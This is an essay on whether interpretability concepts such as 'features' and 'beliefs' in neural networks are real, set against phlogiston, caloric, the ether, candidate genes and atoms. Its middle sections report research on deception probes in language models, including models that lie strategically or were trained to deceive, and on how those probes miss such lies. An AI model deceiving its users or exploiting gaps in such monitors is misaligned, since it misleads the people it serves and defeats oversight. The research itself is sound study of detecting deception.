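# When to abandon an interpretability concept that predicts well but may not be real

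## What are features and beliefs in a neural network, and what would make one unreal?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Developers choose how a network learns, but training sets its internal weights, often billions of them, without anyone deciding what each one is for. Researchers bring with them much of the vocabulary they use to describe what they find in a trained network. Two central words in that vocabulary are "feature" and "belief". For instance, a researcher might say that a language model refused a request because a feature for harmful requests was active, or that it lied because it wrote something other than what it believed.

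Features and beliefs are posits, things that a theory includes to explain what people observe. Caloric, the fluid chemists once used to explain heat, was also a posit, and theories based on it predicted a good deal before physicists dropped it. Explanations that use features and beliefs often predict what a network will do, but researchers dispute whether anything in the network corresponds to these concepts. A realist takes a posit's success as a sign that it probably exists, while an instrumentalist only requires it to be useful. Both need to decide when to keep such a concept, narrow it, split it, or retire it (stop using it in explanations).

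### A direction labelled "deception"

Suppose a company wants an alarm that goes off when its language model deceives a user. The model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). In a mid-sized model, an activation has a few thousand numbers, so researchers can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector in that space. Projecting an activation onto the direction gives one number. If that number tends to be high when the model writes something deceptive and low otherwise, a researcher may well label the direction "deception".

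Researchers usually find such a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, did this with Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They fed the model the beginning of a factual statement ("The blue whale is the...") as if it were the model's own reply. They used the same reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the instruction from the activations at layer 20, and the regression's weights are the direction. They left out the last five tokens of each reply so that the probe could not simply learn whether the statement turned out true.

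The standard measure of how well a deception probe works is AUC (or AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with 0.5 for guesswork. On a dataset of straightforward lies, where a prompt had told the model to lie, the default probe reached 0.984. On questions where the model knew the relevant fact and a prompt put pressure on it to lie, the same probe scored 0.374, which means honest replies tended to score higher than deceptive ones. Earlier work that Natarajan and colleagues review also found that probes of this family flag fiction and role-play as deceptive, perhaps because they respond to the difference between recalling facts and making things up. The probe's direction predicts deception almost perfectly in the easy cases, but that does not settle what the direction represents.

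### Sparse autoencoders

A probe requires a researcher who already knows what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set, and it has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}})$$

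Here $W_{\text{in}}$ and $b_{\text{in}}$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a function that typically turns negative values into zero. The decoder then adds up one direction for each non-zero entry, in proportion to its size, to give the reconstruction $\hat h = W_{\text{out}}z$. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over a large body of text:

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

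The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the sizes of the entries in $z$, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. Designers want few non-zero entries, but a plain count gives the training procedure no slope to follow, so they penalise total size instead. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, that training could then lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by shrinking every entry of $z$ and lengthening the decoder's directions to compensate. Designers prevent this by holding each direction at length one.

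Each entry of $z$ is a latent, which has a direction (its column in the decoder) and a pattern of activity over texts. Researchers name latents after training, often with an automated pipeline that collects the passages on which a latent is most active and describes what they share. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), for example, reports one latent that is active nearly only under truthful instructions and another nearly only under deceptive ones, and calls such latents "deception-associated features". The training loss has no term for deception, or for meaning of any kind. A low loss also doesn't show that the latents are identifiable, i.e. that no incompatible set would fit the available evidence equally well. Successful training therefore leaves open whether a given latent is a feature of the network.

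### Steering and ablation

The evidence so far is correlational. To learn whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers have to intervene on it, which they do in two main ways.

Steering adds the direction $v$ to the activation while the model runs, with a strength $\alpha$ that the experimenter chooses: $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$. If more of the "deception" direction produces more lies, then the direction is at least a handle on lying. Ablation removes a component or a direction to see what behaviour goes with it. For a direction $w$, the experimenter subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along it:

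$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

Neither result is easy to interpret. A steering vector may push several things at once, or work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. A failed ablation is even weaker evidence. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and Socha (2025) searched for deception directions one at a time, projecting out each before looking for the next. They found about 20 in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in some larger ones. If removing a single direction from such a model changes nothing, we learn little, because the other directions still carry the information.

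Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about networks by the evidence they need. A successful probe supports the claim that a property can be decoded from a layer, but not that the model represents the property there, let alone computes with it. They annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the reported method supports, though they acknowledge that some of this only reflects the verbs the field usually uses.

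### What "feature" means

Part of the trouble is that interpretability researchers use "feature" in at least three ways, often without saying which.

Many researchers would define features as computational primitives, the units on which the network's algorithm operates, as a program operates on its variables. This is the most ambitious definition, since it presupposes that there is one clean algorithm to find, and the convincing examples come from toy networks trained on tasks such as modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face). In most experimental work, a feature is more loosely a salient property of the input that the network represents in such a way that manipulating the representation changes behaviour sensibly. The deception direction is a candidate for a feature in this sense. Much theoretical work assumes that features exist. For example, a theorist may give a toy network a list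 of features as its input and study how it packs many of them into few dimensions.

The phrase "the deception feature" can refer either to deception itself or to the direction in the network thought to represent it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the internal structure that does the representing, such as a neuron or a direction. The content is what it represents, such as a curve in an image or positive sentiment in a review. Vehicles affect one another inside the network, and their content explains why. An experimenter can therefore find a vehicle that does drive the model's output and still name it after the wrong property.

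Joshi and colleagues list individual neurons, directions, SAE latents and the nodes of circuits (subnetworks that carry out a particular task) as candidate vehicles. Barez and colleagues do not choose among these. They define a feature associated with a concept as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the presence of the concept and is causally relevant to it. The structure may be a direction or a curved surface, and the network may contain others associated with the same concept.

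What counts as a failure depends on how one defines a feature. For Barez and colleagues, a direction that predicts deception but has no effect on anything is not a feature. Joshi and colleagues call any subspace of the representation a feature and leave further evidence to settle whether it means anything. Under that definition, features trivially exist, and a sceptic can only object that a given one is uninteresting. Some disagreements about whether features are real are probably disagreements about which definition to use.

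### What it takes to believe something

A label like "deception" also involves beliefs. On a standard philosophical account, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to form a false belief, and to lie is to assert what one does not believe. So fiction, jokes and honest mistakes are not lies, and a "deception" probe that activates on a short story is misnamed. To say that a model believes Paris is the capital of France is to claim that some internal state has that whole proposition as its content, that the model treats the proposition as true (rather than, say, as something to bring about), and that the state drives behaviour that fits it. This is a stronger claim than that the information is present somewhere in the model's activations. Williams and colleagues trace the last condition, that the model uses the state, to the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who raised it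 against early claims to have read models' beliefs from their activations with probes. Whether present models meet these conditions is controversial, and they may well meet them only in part.

### Three grades of "not real"

When a critic calls a feature or a belief unreal, the charge can have three quite different strengths.

In the most severe case, the feature or belief is absent from the network. The pattern that the probe or SAE found came from the method or from accidents of a small dataset, and nothing in the activations corresponds to the concept. A sufficiently flexible probe can produce such a pattern by computing the property itself from unrelated signals. One way to check is to run the same procedure on a null model, a comparison system known to lack the feature or belief, such as a network with random weights.

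A milder objection is that a direction is present in the activations but the model doesn't use it. For example, the direction might distinguish deceptive replies from honest ones, although nothing downstream depends on the difference. An alarm could still use it to detect deception. But it could not explain *why* the model lied, and it would not be a feature in the sense of a computational primitive, which is by definition something the computation uses.

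Finally, a network may contain and use a direction that researchers have mislabeled. For example, a direction labeled "deception" might instead encode that the model is playing a role.

A probe can score very well on test data and still be described wrongly. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives an example. A prompt tells the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu fitted a "truth" probe on conversations with allies only. In those conversations the true bit and the answer that the task prescribes are always the same, so the data cannot show which of them the probe reads. With rivals, they are opposite. On a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned, through rewards, to deceive rivals every time, the probe scored an AUC of 0.006 as a detector of truth, and therefore 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed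 answer. Someone who trusted the label would have concluded that the model had hidden or lost the truth. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit perfectly, though it also had about twice as many examples to learn from, so separating the two labels may not account for the whole gain. Jayabahu did not test whether the model uses either quantity, so the case shows that the probe's name was misleading, but not whether the direction it found affects the model's behavior.

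### What researchers can give up

Evidence against a "deception" direction does not necessarily count against deception itself. A researcher could respond by giving up any of four things, some of which would be much greater losses than others.

The easiest part of a feature to give up is its label. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play a game in which it lied about which faction it belonged to. They then searched an SAE for latents whose automatic labels mentioned deception, and raised and lowered their activations. The model kept lying. They suggest that either the SAE fails to capture the mechanism behind strategic lying or the labels are inaccurate. If the labels are inaccurate, researchers can keep the latents and discard only the labels.

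If the SAE is at fault, the failure counts against the method, or at least one application of it. Probes offer a clearer example. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, studied deception probes that failed when the style of the text changed. Retraining them on a wider range of styles brought the mean AUC on unseen styles to about 0.98. The narrow training set had caused the failure, and it could be replaced without abandoning the concept of deception.

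A hypothesis is a claim about how the network encodes something. Kumar compares four for deception: a single direction, a subspace of several dimensions, a cone, and a proxy for "computational entropy". Boxo and colleagues counted many directions, which is evidence against the single direction but is consistent with a subspace. The entropy hypothesis is a more serious challenge. If it were true, the probes would be tracking something that merely accompanies deception, and it would be wrong to describe them as tracking deception itself, however well they scored.

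Giving up the concept of deception means no longer explaining anything the model does by saying that it deceived someone, regardless of the probe or geometry. The results of Natarajan and colleagues challenge the concept most directly, and they suggest splitting it. The best single probe raised the mean AUC over ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset, from a set built around types such as concealment and lying under pressure, raised it to 0.797. That comparison overstates the advantage of specialised probes because the choice was made after seeing the scores, although experiments on synthetic data suggest that someone who knows the type of deception in advance can get much of the gain. Even taken at face value, the comparison would support replacing one concept with several narrower ones, each still a kind of deception.

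Likewise, a case for retiring the concept of a feature would need more than the failure of SAEs and of the strong linear representation hypothesis. If SAEs failed altogether, researchers would lose a method of finding features. If some features turned out not to be directions, researchers would have to give up the strong form of the hypothesis, which holds that networks represent *all* features as directions, but they could keep the weak form, which holds that networks represent some features that way.

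## Which scientific concepts were dropped after predicting well, and what ended them?

Other sciences have dropped concepts that predicted well. Chemists gave up phlogiston, physicists gave up caloric and the luminiferous ether, and psychiatric geneticists have largely given up the "candidate genes" they once thought caused depression. Scientists had similar doubts about atoms but kept the concept.

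### Phlogiston

Eighteenth-century chemists believed that metals and everything combustible contain a substance called phlogiston, which escapes when something burns. They thought that heating a metal in air also drives out its phlogiston, leaving a dull powder called a calx (today, an oxide). Heating the calx with charcoal, which they believed was rich in phlogiston, turns it back into metal. As Mapping Ignorance's *Is water H₂O?* recounts, one substance explained burning, the change from metal to calx, and the recovery of the metal.

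The phlogiston theory's best prediction came in 1783. Joseph Priestley thought that "inflammable air" (hydrogen) was phlogiston. If so, a calx heated in that gas should absorb it and become metal. He enclosed minium, a calx of lead, in inflammable air and heated it with a burning lens. Lead appeared, and Priestley concluded that the calx had absorbed phlogiston from the gas.

The trouble was weight. A metal gets heavier when it turns into a calx, although it has supposedly lost something. Antoine Lavoisier, who began to work out his views in 1772, held that the metal takes up oxygen from the air. He applied this to Priestley's own experiment. The calx must have lost weight as it became lead, so oxygen had left it, and that oxygen must have combined with the inflammable air to make water. In modern notation:

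$$\text{Pb}_3\text{O}_4 + 4\,\text{H}_2 \rightarrow 3\,\text{Pb} + 4\,\text{H}_2\text{O}$$

Priestley had done the experiment over water and had not noticed any new water. He repeated it over mercury, and there it was.

Henry Cavendish's version of the phlogiston theory could also explain why a calx and hydrogen produce metal and water, so this result did not refute the theory. He took hydrogen to be water with phlogiston added, and oxygen to be water with phlogiston removed. A calx was then a metal that had lost its phlogiston and gained water. When it reacted with hydrogen, it took back phlogiston and became metal again, leaving the water from both the calx and the hydrogen. Cavendish wrote in 1784 that adding oxygen to a body "comes to the same thing" as removing its phlogiston and adding water, so experiments could hardly decide between the oxygen and phlogiston theories.

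Lavoisier's theory had failures too, and the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes several in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*. Lavoisier thought that all acids contain oxygen, but muriatic (hydrochloric) acid contains none, and he never extracted any from it. For the same reason, he expected burning hydrogen to produce an acid, but he found none when he looked in 1777 and again in 1781–82. He also attributed the heat of a fire to the oxygen gas it consumes, yet gunpowder burns without oxygen gas. Chang finds it hard to say whether the phlogiston theory or Lavoisier's fitted the evidence worse.

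Chang shows that chemists abandoned phlogiston more slowly and messily than the usual account suggests. That account has the change taking about 20 years, from 1772 until Richard Kirwan, one of phlogiston's last prominent defenders in Europe, gave it up. But Priestley was still defending phlogiston in print in 1796, and until about 1810 some chemists hoped, and others feared, that Humphry Davy would bring it back. Chang thinks Lavoisier's campaign may have defeated phlogiston, but that a more gradual change kept it from returning. Chemists were coming to explain reactions as the regrouping of stable components, and to track those components by weight. Phlogiston belonged to an older way of thinking, in which a "principle" gives a body its properties by combining with it.

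Chang has argued that chemists dropped phlogiston too soon, and that keeping it would have benefited chemistry. *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (Kusch, 2015) describes the wider view behind this argument, that science progresses better when a discipline maintains several incompatible systems of practice. Many chemists around 1790 took a middle course and split the old concept, using oxygen to account for weights and keeping phlogiston for what we would now call energy. *Lost in innovation*, a LessWrong essay that draws on Chang, estimates that retiring phlogiston instead delayed the understanding of the role of energy and electrons in chemistry by decades.

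We cannot test whether keeping phlogiston would have helped chemistry. Hricko (2017), in *Scientific Rationality*, doubts the supposed benefits and points out that the identification of phlogiston with hydrogen was fairly well entrenched by the early nineteenth century. He concludes that chemists could rationally have eliminated phlogiston or kept it. Chang's own history counts somewhat against Chang's argument, because most of the younger chemists who turned against Lavoisier after 1800 had every opportunity to take phlogiston up again and did not.

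### Caloric

Lavoisier's chemistry eliminated phlogiston but relied on another invisible substance, caloric, the fluid of heat. People at the time noticed the resemblance. The historians of science Boantza and Gal quote James St John, who accepted the oxygen theory but wrote in 1788 that the matter of heat was "still phlogiston with its most distinguishing attributes".

Caloric was indestructible, and its particles repelled one another, which explained why heat spreads and warm bodies expand. Caloric could also become latent, meaning it took part in expansion or melting without showing up on a thermometer.

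Its most impressive success concerned the speed of sound. Sound travels through a gas at $u = \sqrt{dp/d\rho}$, where $p$ is pressure and $\rho$ is density, so what matters is how sharply the pressure rises when the gas is squeezed. Isaac Newton assumed in effect that the temperature stays constant, in which case pressure is proportional to density and $u = \sqrt{p/\rho}$. For air at 0 °C and normal pressure:

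$$u = \sqrt{\frac{101{,}325}{1.293}} \approx 280 \text{ m/s}$$

The measured speed of sound is about 331 m/s, and Newton knew that his calculated figure was too low. *Laplace and the Speed of Sound* (Finn, 1964) reports that Newton made up the difference by supposing that sound crosses the solid particles of air instantly and by allowing for water vapour.

Pierre-Simon Laplace had found the real reason by 1802. Squeezing air warms it, and a sound wave squeezes and releases the air too quickly for the heat to escape. The extra warmth raises the pressure further, which makes the wave travel faster. The correction is the square root of a ratio, conventionally written $\gamma$, between the heat needed to warm air at constant pressure and the heat needed to warm it by the same amount at constant volume. For air $\gamma$ is about 1.4:

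$$u = 280 \times \sqrt{1.4} \approx 331 \text{ m/s}$$

Laplace reasoned about this in terms of caloric. In *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water* (1816), he argued that when air warms at constant pressure, only part of the caloric raises the temperature, while the rest becomes latent as the air expands, and compression releases it. He estimated $\gamma$ from Delaroche and Bérard's finding that air at 36% higher pressure gave off 24% more heat. He divided 0.36 by 0.24 to get 1.5, and calculated a speed of sound of 345 m/s in air at 6 °C, against an observed 337 m/s.

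The agreement was partly luck. Finn points out that the second measurement should have been 36% higher, not 24%. With the right figure, Laplace's method would have given a ratio of exactly 1, and so no correction. Laplace also changed his account of caloric in 1821 and again in 1822, each time keeping it consistent with the faulty data. He first used a direct measurement of the ratio, 1.3748, in 1823. It gave 337.7 m/s after an allowance for water vapour, compared with 340.9 m/s for the best new observation. By then the calculation no longer depended on any particular theory of heat.

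Evidence against caloric had appeared much earlier. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon with a blunt tool produced heat for as long as the horses kept turning it. If heat were an indestructible fluid, the metal should eventually have run out of it. The next year Davy reported melting ice by rubbing two pieces together. Mendoza (1961), in *A sketch for a history of early thermodynamics*, notes that standard accounts credit these two experiments with destroying the basis of the caloric theory, and then have to skip half a century to James Joule.

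Plenty happened in between. In 1824 Sadi Carnot used caloric to work out how much work a heat engine can do, comparing the fall of caloric from a hot body to a cold one with water falling through a mill. A rival idea, that heat is a form of motion, already had prominent supporters in London around 1800, but it could not yet match results like these. In the 1840s Joule measured how much work it takes to produce a given amount of heat, most famously by stirring water with paddle wheels, and his value also gave the warming of compressed air that Laplace's correction required. Rudolf Clausius then showed in 1850 how to keep Carnot's main result without caloric. Carnot had assumed that all the heat entering an engine comes out again at the lower temperature. Clausius let some of it turn into work:

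$$Q_{\text{in}} = W + Q_{\text{out}}$$

From Rumford's cannon to Clausius took 52 years.

### The luminiferous ether

Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light, as a wave, needed something to travel through, so they supposed that a medium called the luminiferous ether fills all of space. They could then explain interference, the bending of light around edges and, once they took the waves to vibrate sideways, polarisation.

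In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory of diffraction in a prize competition of the Paris Academy of Sciences. Siméon Denis Poisson, one of the judges, favoured the view that light consists of particles. He showed that if Fresnel's theory was right, the shadow of a small round disc would have a bright spot at its centre, which seemed absurd. The theory predicts the spot because every point on the disc's rim is the same distance from the centre of the shadow, so the waves that pass the rim arrive there in step and reinforce each other. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot, and Fresnel won the prize.

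The ether gave difficulties from early on, since sideways vibrations require a medium that resists shearing, as a solid does, and yet the planets move through it freely. But the famous trouble came from an experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley in 1887. The Earth orbits the Sun at about 30 km/s, so an ether at rest should stream past the laboratory. Light sent along the stream and back should take slightly longer than light sent the same distance $L$ across it and back:

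$$t_{\text{along}} = \frac{2L}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{1-v^2/c^2}, \qquad t_{\text{across}} = \frac{2L}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}$$

Here $v$ is the Earth's speed and $c$ is the speed of light. Michelson and Morley combined the two beams to form a pattern of light and dark fringes, then turned the apparatus through 90 degrees to swap the beams' roles. The pattern should have shifted by about $2Lv^2/\lambda c^2$ fringes, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. Mirrors lengthened the path to 11 metres, so the expected shift was 0.4 of a fringe. They reported a shift certainly smaller than a twentieth of that, and probably smaller than a fortieth.

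Physicists did not give up the ether at that point. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz independently proposed that objects moving through it shrink in the direction of motion by a factor of $\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$. Including this contraction in the first formula makes the two times equal. Lorentz later developed this idea into a theory of moving bodies that accounted for the null result and much else.

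In 1905, eighteen years after Michelson and Morley's experiment, Albert Einstein derived Lorentz's equations from two principles: the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion, and light in empty space always travels at the same speed. The derivation did not use the ether, which Einstein called superfluous. Lorentz continued to believe in an ether until his death in 1928, and no measurement forced him to stop, because his mature theory and Einstein's made the same predictions.

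### Candidate genes for depression

Twin studies attribute about 37% of the variation in depression between people to genetic differences. Before researchers could cheaply scan whole genomes, they looked for the genes responsible by choosing likely candidates on biological grounds. The favourite was a gene that helps recycle serotonin, a chemical messenger that many antidepressants act on. A stretch of DNA near this gene, called 5-HTTLPR, comes in a short and a long version.

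The best-known result came from Avshalom Caspi and colleagues, who reported in 2003 that stressful events raised the risk of depression more in people who carried the short version of the gene. Their claim was partly a response to studies of the gene on its own, which had given inconsistent results. An effect that depended on stress could explain the inconsistency.

The new studies had the same problem. A review of work from 2000 to 2009 on such gene–environment interactions found that 96% of new findings were statistically significant, but only 27% of replication attempts were. The median study had 345 participants. Meanwhile, whole-genome scans were turning up only tiny effects. Even the strongest signal in a 2018 scan for depression would take about 34,000 participants to detect reliably.

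Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, tested the 18 genes that researchers had studied most often in connection with depression. They preregistered their main analyses and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. For 16 of the genes, they tested whether the best-known variants were associated with eight measures of depression, both alone and in combination with stressors such as childhood trauma and poverty.

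One of the 16 variants passed the deliberately lenient threshold on its own, with an effect of under 2% on the severity of current symptoms. None of the interactions passed. Border and colleagues then compared the 18 genes as a set with all the other genes in the genome, which served as a null model, and found the set no more strongly associated with depression. One gene, DRD2, showed an association in one dataset but not in the other.

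Border and colleagues used simulations to test whether large studies had missed the effects because they often measure depression crudely. Their study would almost certainly have detected effects of the size that small studies could find, even if half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma records had been random. Their data also showed expected associations, including that childhood trauma multiplied the odds of depression by about 1.66.

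How can a literature produce so many positive findings about nothing? Pollanen (2026), in *The Certainty Bound*, gives the arithmetic for significance tests in general. Let $\pi$ be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and let $\Lambda$ be the chance of detecting a real effect divided by the chance of a false alarm. The share of significant findings that are true is then:

$$\frac{\pi\Lambda}{\pi\Lambda + (1-\pi)}$$

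Suppose one candidate gene in 100 has a real effect, and each study detects real effects 80% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Then $\Lambda$ is 80/5 = 16, and only 14% of significant findings are true. Larger samples barely help, since even perfect detection would raise that figure only to 17%. Genome scans avoid this problem with a much stricter threshold, which has a false-alarm rate of 5 in 100 million per test.

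The rival account holds that a very large number of variants influence depression, each very slightly. Matthew Keller, the senior author, stressed in University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019) that the team was not denying that depression is heritable. By then researchers had published more than 1,500 studies on over 200 candidate genes, according to the review *Major Depressive Disorder*, and an expert panel at the US National Institute of Mental Health had recommended abandoning the approach. If the trouble began with the failed replications around 2000, researchers took about two decades to abandon candidate-gene studies, and a few have continued. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* is a later example, but it found no significant associations and presents this as further support for moving to genome-wide scans.

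### Atoms

Atomic theory explained why elements combine in fixed proportions and why gases behave as they do, but it gave the wrong value for $\gamma$, the ratio Laplace had needed for the speed of sound. James Clerk Maxwell calculated in 1860 that $\gamma$ should be 4/3 if gas molecules are small bodies that fly about and spin in every direction. For air it is about 1.4. Maxwell told the British Association that this discrepancy overturned the whole hypothesis. Quantum theory later explained it, because it implies that air molecules do not spin about their long axis at ordinary temperatures.

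Some distinguished scientists doubted for decades that atoms were real. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald wanted to base physical science on energy, and the physicist Ernst Mach regarded atoms as at best a convenient device. Measurements of Avogadro's number changed the minds of Ostwald and most other doubters. This number, $N$, is the number of molecules in one mole of a substance (for air, about 29 grams).

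Jean Perrin's best-known method used grains of gamboge, a yellow resin, suspended in water. If molecules exist and constantly jostle the grains, the grains should thin out with height as the atmosphere does, but much faster because they are heavier than air molecules. Perrin counted them under a microscope. With grains about 0.2 micrometres in radius, the number halved every 30 micrometres. In air, the density halves about every 6 kilometres, which is 200 million times further. So a grain's effective mass, meaning its mass minus that of the water it displaces, must be about 200 million times the mass of an air molecule. From the grain's size and density, Perrin could calculate that its effective mass was roughly $8 \times 10^{-18}$ kg. One molecule of air therefore has a mass of about $4 \times 10^{-26}$ kg, and 29 grams of air contain about $7 \times 10^{23}$ molecules.

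A single estimate of this kind would not have settled much. But Einstein had also derived, in 1905, how far a grain should wander in a given time:

$$\langle x^2 \rangle = \frac{RT}{3\pi\eta a N}\,t$$

Here $\langle x^2 \rangle$ is the average squared displacement in one direction after time $t$, $R$ is the gas constant, $T$ the temperature, $\eta$ the viscosity of the liquid and $a$ the radius of the grain. Perrin's group tracked individual grains and again found a value for $N$ close to $7 \times 10^{23}$. Others had estimated $N$ from the blue of the sky, the spectrum of hot bodies and the helium emitted by radium. The estimates that Perrin collected in *Les Atomes* (1913) range from about $6 \times 10^{23}$ to $7.5 \times 10^{23}$, and the modern value is $6.02 \times 10^{23}$. Some of the methods share assumptions, but it is hard to think of a mistake that would produce the same wrong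 value from both the colour of the sky and the decay of radium.

### Why atoms stayed and the others went

| Posit | Main trouble | Successor | Approximate gap | What the successor kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phlogiston | Weight gain, from 1772 | Oxygen chemistry | 20 years | Burning and calcination as one kind of process |
| Caloric | Heat from friction, 1798 | Thermodynamics | 52 years | Laplace's correction, Carnot's result on engines |
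| Ether | Null result, 1887 | Special relativity | 18 years | Fresnel's account of diffraction, Lorentz's equations |
| Candidate genes | Failed replications, around 2000 | Many variants of tiny effect | 20 years | The heritability of depression |

The dates are rough because deciding when trouble became serious and when a concept fell out of use takes judgement. Even so, they make it hard to argue that an anomaly alone ended any of the first three concepts. Defenders of each found a way to accommodate the anomalous result, and some of their proposals were reasonable. Cavendish's chemistry was coherent, and Lorentz's equations are still in use. Physicists also kept atoms after 1860, though Maxwell's own verdict that year, taken literally, would have required dropping them.

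Candidate genes for depression come closest to an exception. The hypothesis implied effects large enough for small studies to find, and Border and colleagues had a large enough sample to rule such effects out. They also tested in advance the main explanations that could have excused a failure to find them, including that the effects depend on stress. But genome-wide studies had already supplied a better account of how depression is inherited, which made the old one much easier to abandon. A more basic difference from the other cases is that phlogiston, caloric and the ether led people to predictions that came true, while most of the candidate genes' apparent success resulted from small samples and selective publication.

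Throughout caloric's last 50 years, scientists had a rival theory, that heat is motion. It displaced caloric only once Joule and Clausius could use it to recover the results that had made caloric useful. They could do this because those results depended less on the fluid than they had seemed to. Laplace's correction requires that compression warms the air and that the heat stays put for the duration of a vibration, but it does not require heat to be a substance. Fresnel's calculation of the bright spot likewise adds up waves without using any mechanical property of the ether. Realists and instrumentalists disagree about whether such successes were ever evidence that caloric or the ether existed.

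Unrelated methods agreed on a definite quantity for atoms, but not for the concepts that were dropped. Estimates of the Earth's speed through the ether disagreed sharply. Physicists explained the slight apparent shift in the positions of stars over the year by supposing that the Earth moves through the ether at its full orbital speed of 30 km/s, but Michelson and Morley's experiment implied a relative speed of probably less than a sixth of that. With caloric, Laplace kept revising his account of how the fluid behaved to fit one set of measurements, which were wrong.

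Researchers rarely put features in neural networks through a test like Perrin's. For example, Boxo and colleagues' counts of deception directions all came from a single procedure. If a method that did not use probes produced a similar count for the same model, that would be better evidence that the directions belong to the network than another high score from the same kind of probe.

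## Does predicting well show that a concept refers to something real?

Realists base their case on successes like Fresnel's bright spot. In the best-known statement of that case, Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". If electrons didn't exist, it would be hard to explain why theories about them work so well.

### The no-miracles argument

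Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, set the argument out in steps before attacking it. Slightly rearranged, it goes as follows:

1. Theories in the mature sciences predict and explain a great deal.
2. If those theories are approximately true, and their central terms refer to real things, we should expect them to succeed.
3. If they are not, their success is a miracle.
4. We should prefer a good explanation to a miracle.
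5. So the theories are probably approximately true, and their central terms probably refer.

A term refers if it picks out something that exists. Putnam held that a term can refer even if the description attached to it is partly wrong. John Dalton was wrong about much of what atoms are like, but atoms fit his description well enough for his word "atom" to refer to them. Nothing fits the descriptions of phlogiston or the ether, so those terms do not refer.

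Laudan thought premise 2 was false. Most eighteenth-century chemists gave up on atoms because atomic theory explained so little, and for about thirty years geologists had little success with Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents. Yet atoms exist and continents move. A theorist can be right that something exists but wrong about nearly everything it does. Similarly, a network might represent deception even if every probe trained to detect it so far has failed.

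Laudan's better-known argument is directed at premise 3:

1. Many past theories predicted and explained well.
2. As far as we can now tell, the central terms of many of them referred to nothing.
3. A theory whose central terms refer to nothing is not approximately true.
4. So theories can succeed, and often have, without being approximately true.
5. So the success of a present theory is not a good reason to think that its central terms refer.

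Philosophers call this the pessimistic induction, though the name better suits the bolder conclusion that our own theories will probably be abandoned as the ether theory was. Laudan listed a dozen successful theories whose terms do not refer to anything real, including those of phlogiston, caloric and the ether. He guessed that one could find half a dozen of these for every successful theory whose terms do refer, but he did not count them.

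Some of Laudan's examples are weak. Few people would now call the medical theory of the four humours a predictive success, and realists often restrict their claim to mature sciences to exclude such cases. Laudan replied that some realists define a mature science as one whose new theories preserve the old ones, which makes the claim true by definition. The restriction also doesn't exclude the ether, which belonged to nineteenth-century physics and which Maxwell considered better confirmed than any other theoretical entity.

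### Novel predictions

Realists can also raise the standard for success. A theory with enough adjustable parts will fit almost any data its author already has, just as astronomers could fit any planetary path by adding enough epicycles (circles on circles). Many realists therefore count only novel predictions, roughly those of results that the theorist did not use to build the theory. This standard removes the humours and most of the other ancient and medieval examples from Laudan's list.

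Fresnel's ether theory of light meets even the requirement that a theory predict something novel. He had not built it to produce the bright spot at the center of a disk's shadow, and Laudan remarked that if this was not empirical success, nothing was. Requiring novelty makes it less likely that a theory succeeds by luck or adjustment, but a theory can meet the requirement even if its central term refers to nothing.

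### The parts that did the work

Philip Kitcher, in 1993, and Stathis Psillos, in 1999, answered Laudan by arguing that only some of a theory's claims contribute to a given prediction. Kitcher distinguished "working" posits from ones that scientists merely took for granted. On Psillos's stricter test, a successful prediction supports a claim only if the prediction depends on it and no reasonable substitute would do. This view, selective realism, handles caloric and the bright spot well, since neither Laplace's correction nor Fresnel's calculation depended on the substance that its author believed in.

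Laudan had already pointed out a drawback of this view. Realists used to argue that a successful test supports a whole theory, including its deepest claims. If the test supports only some parts, the deepest claims may be among those that nobody has tested.

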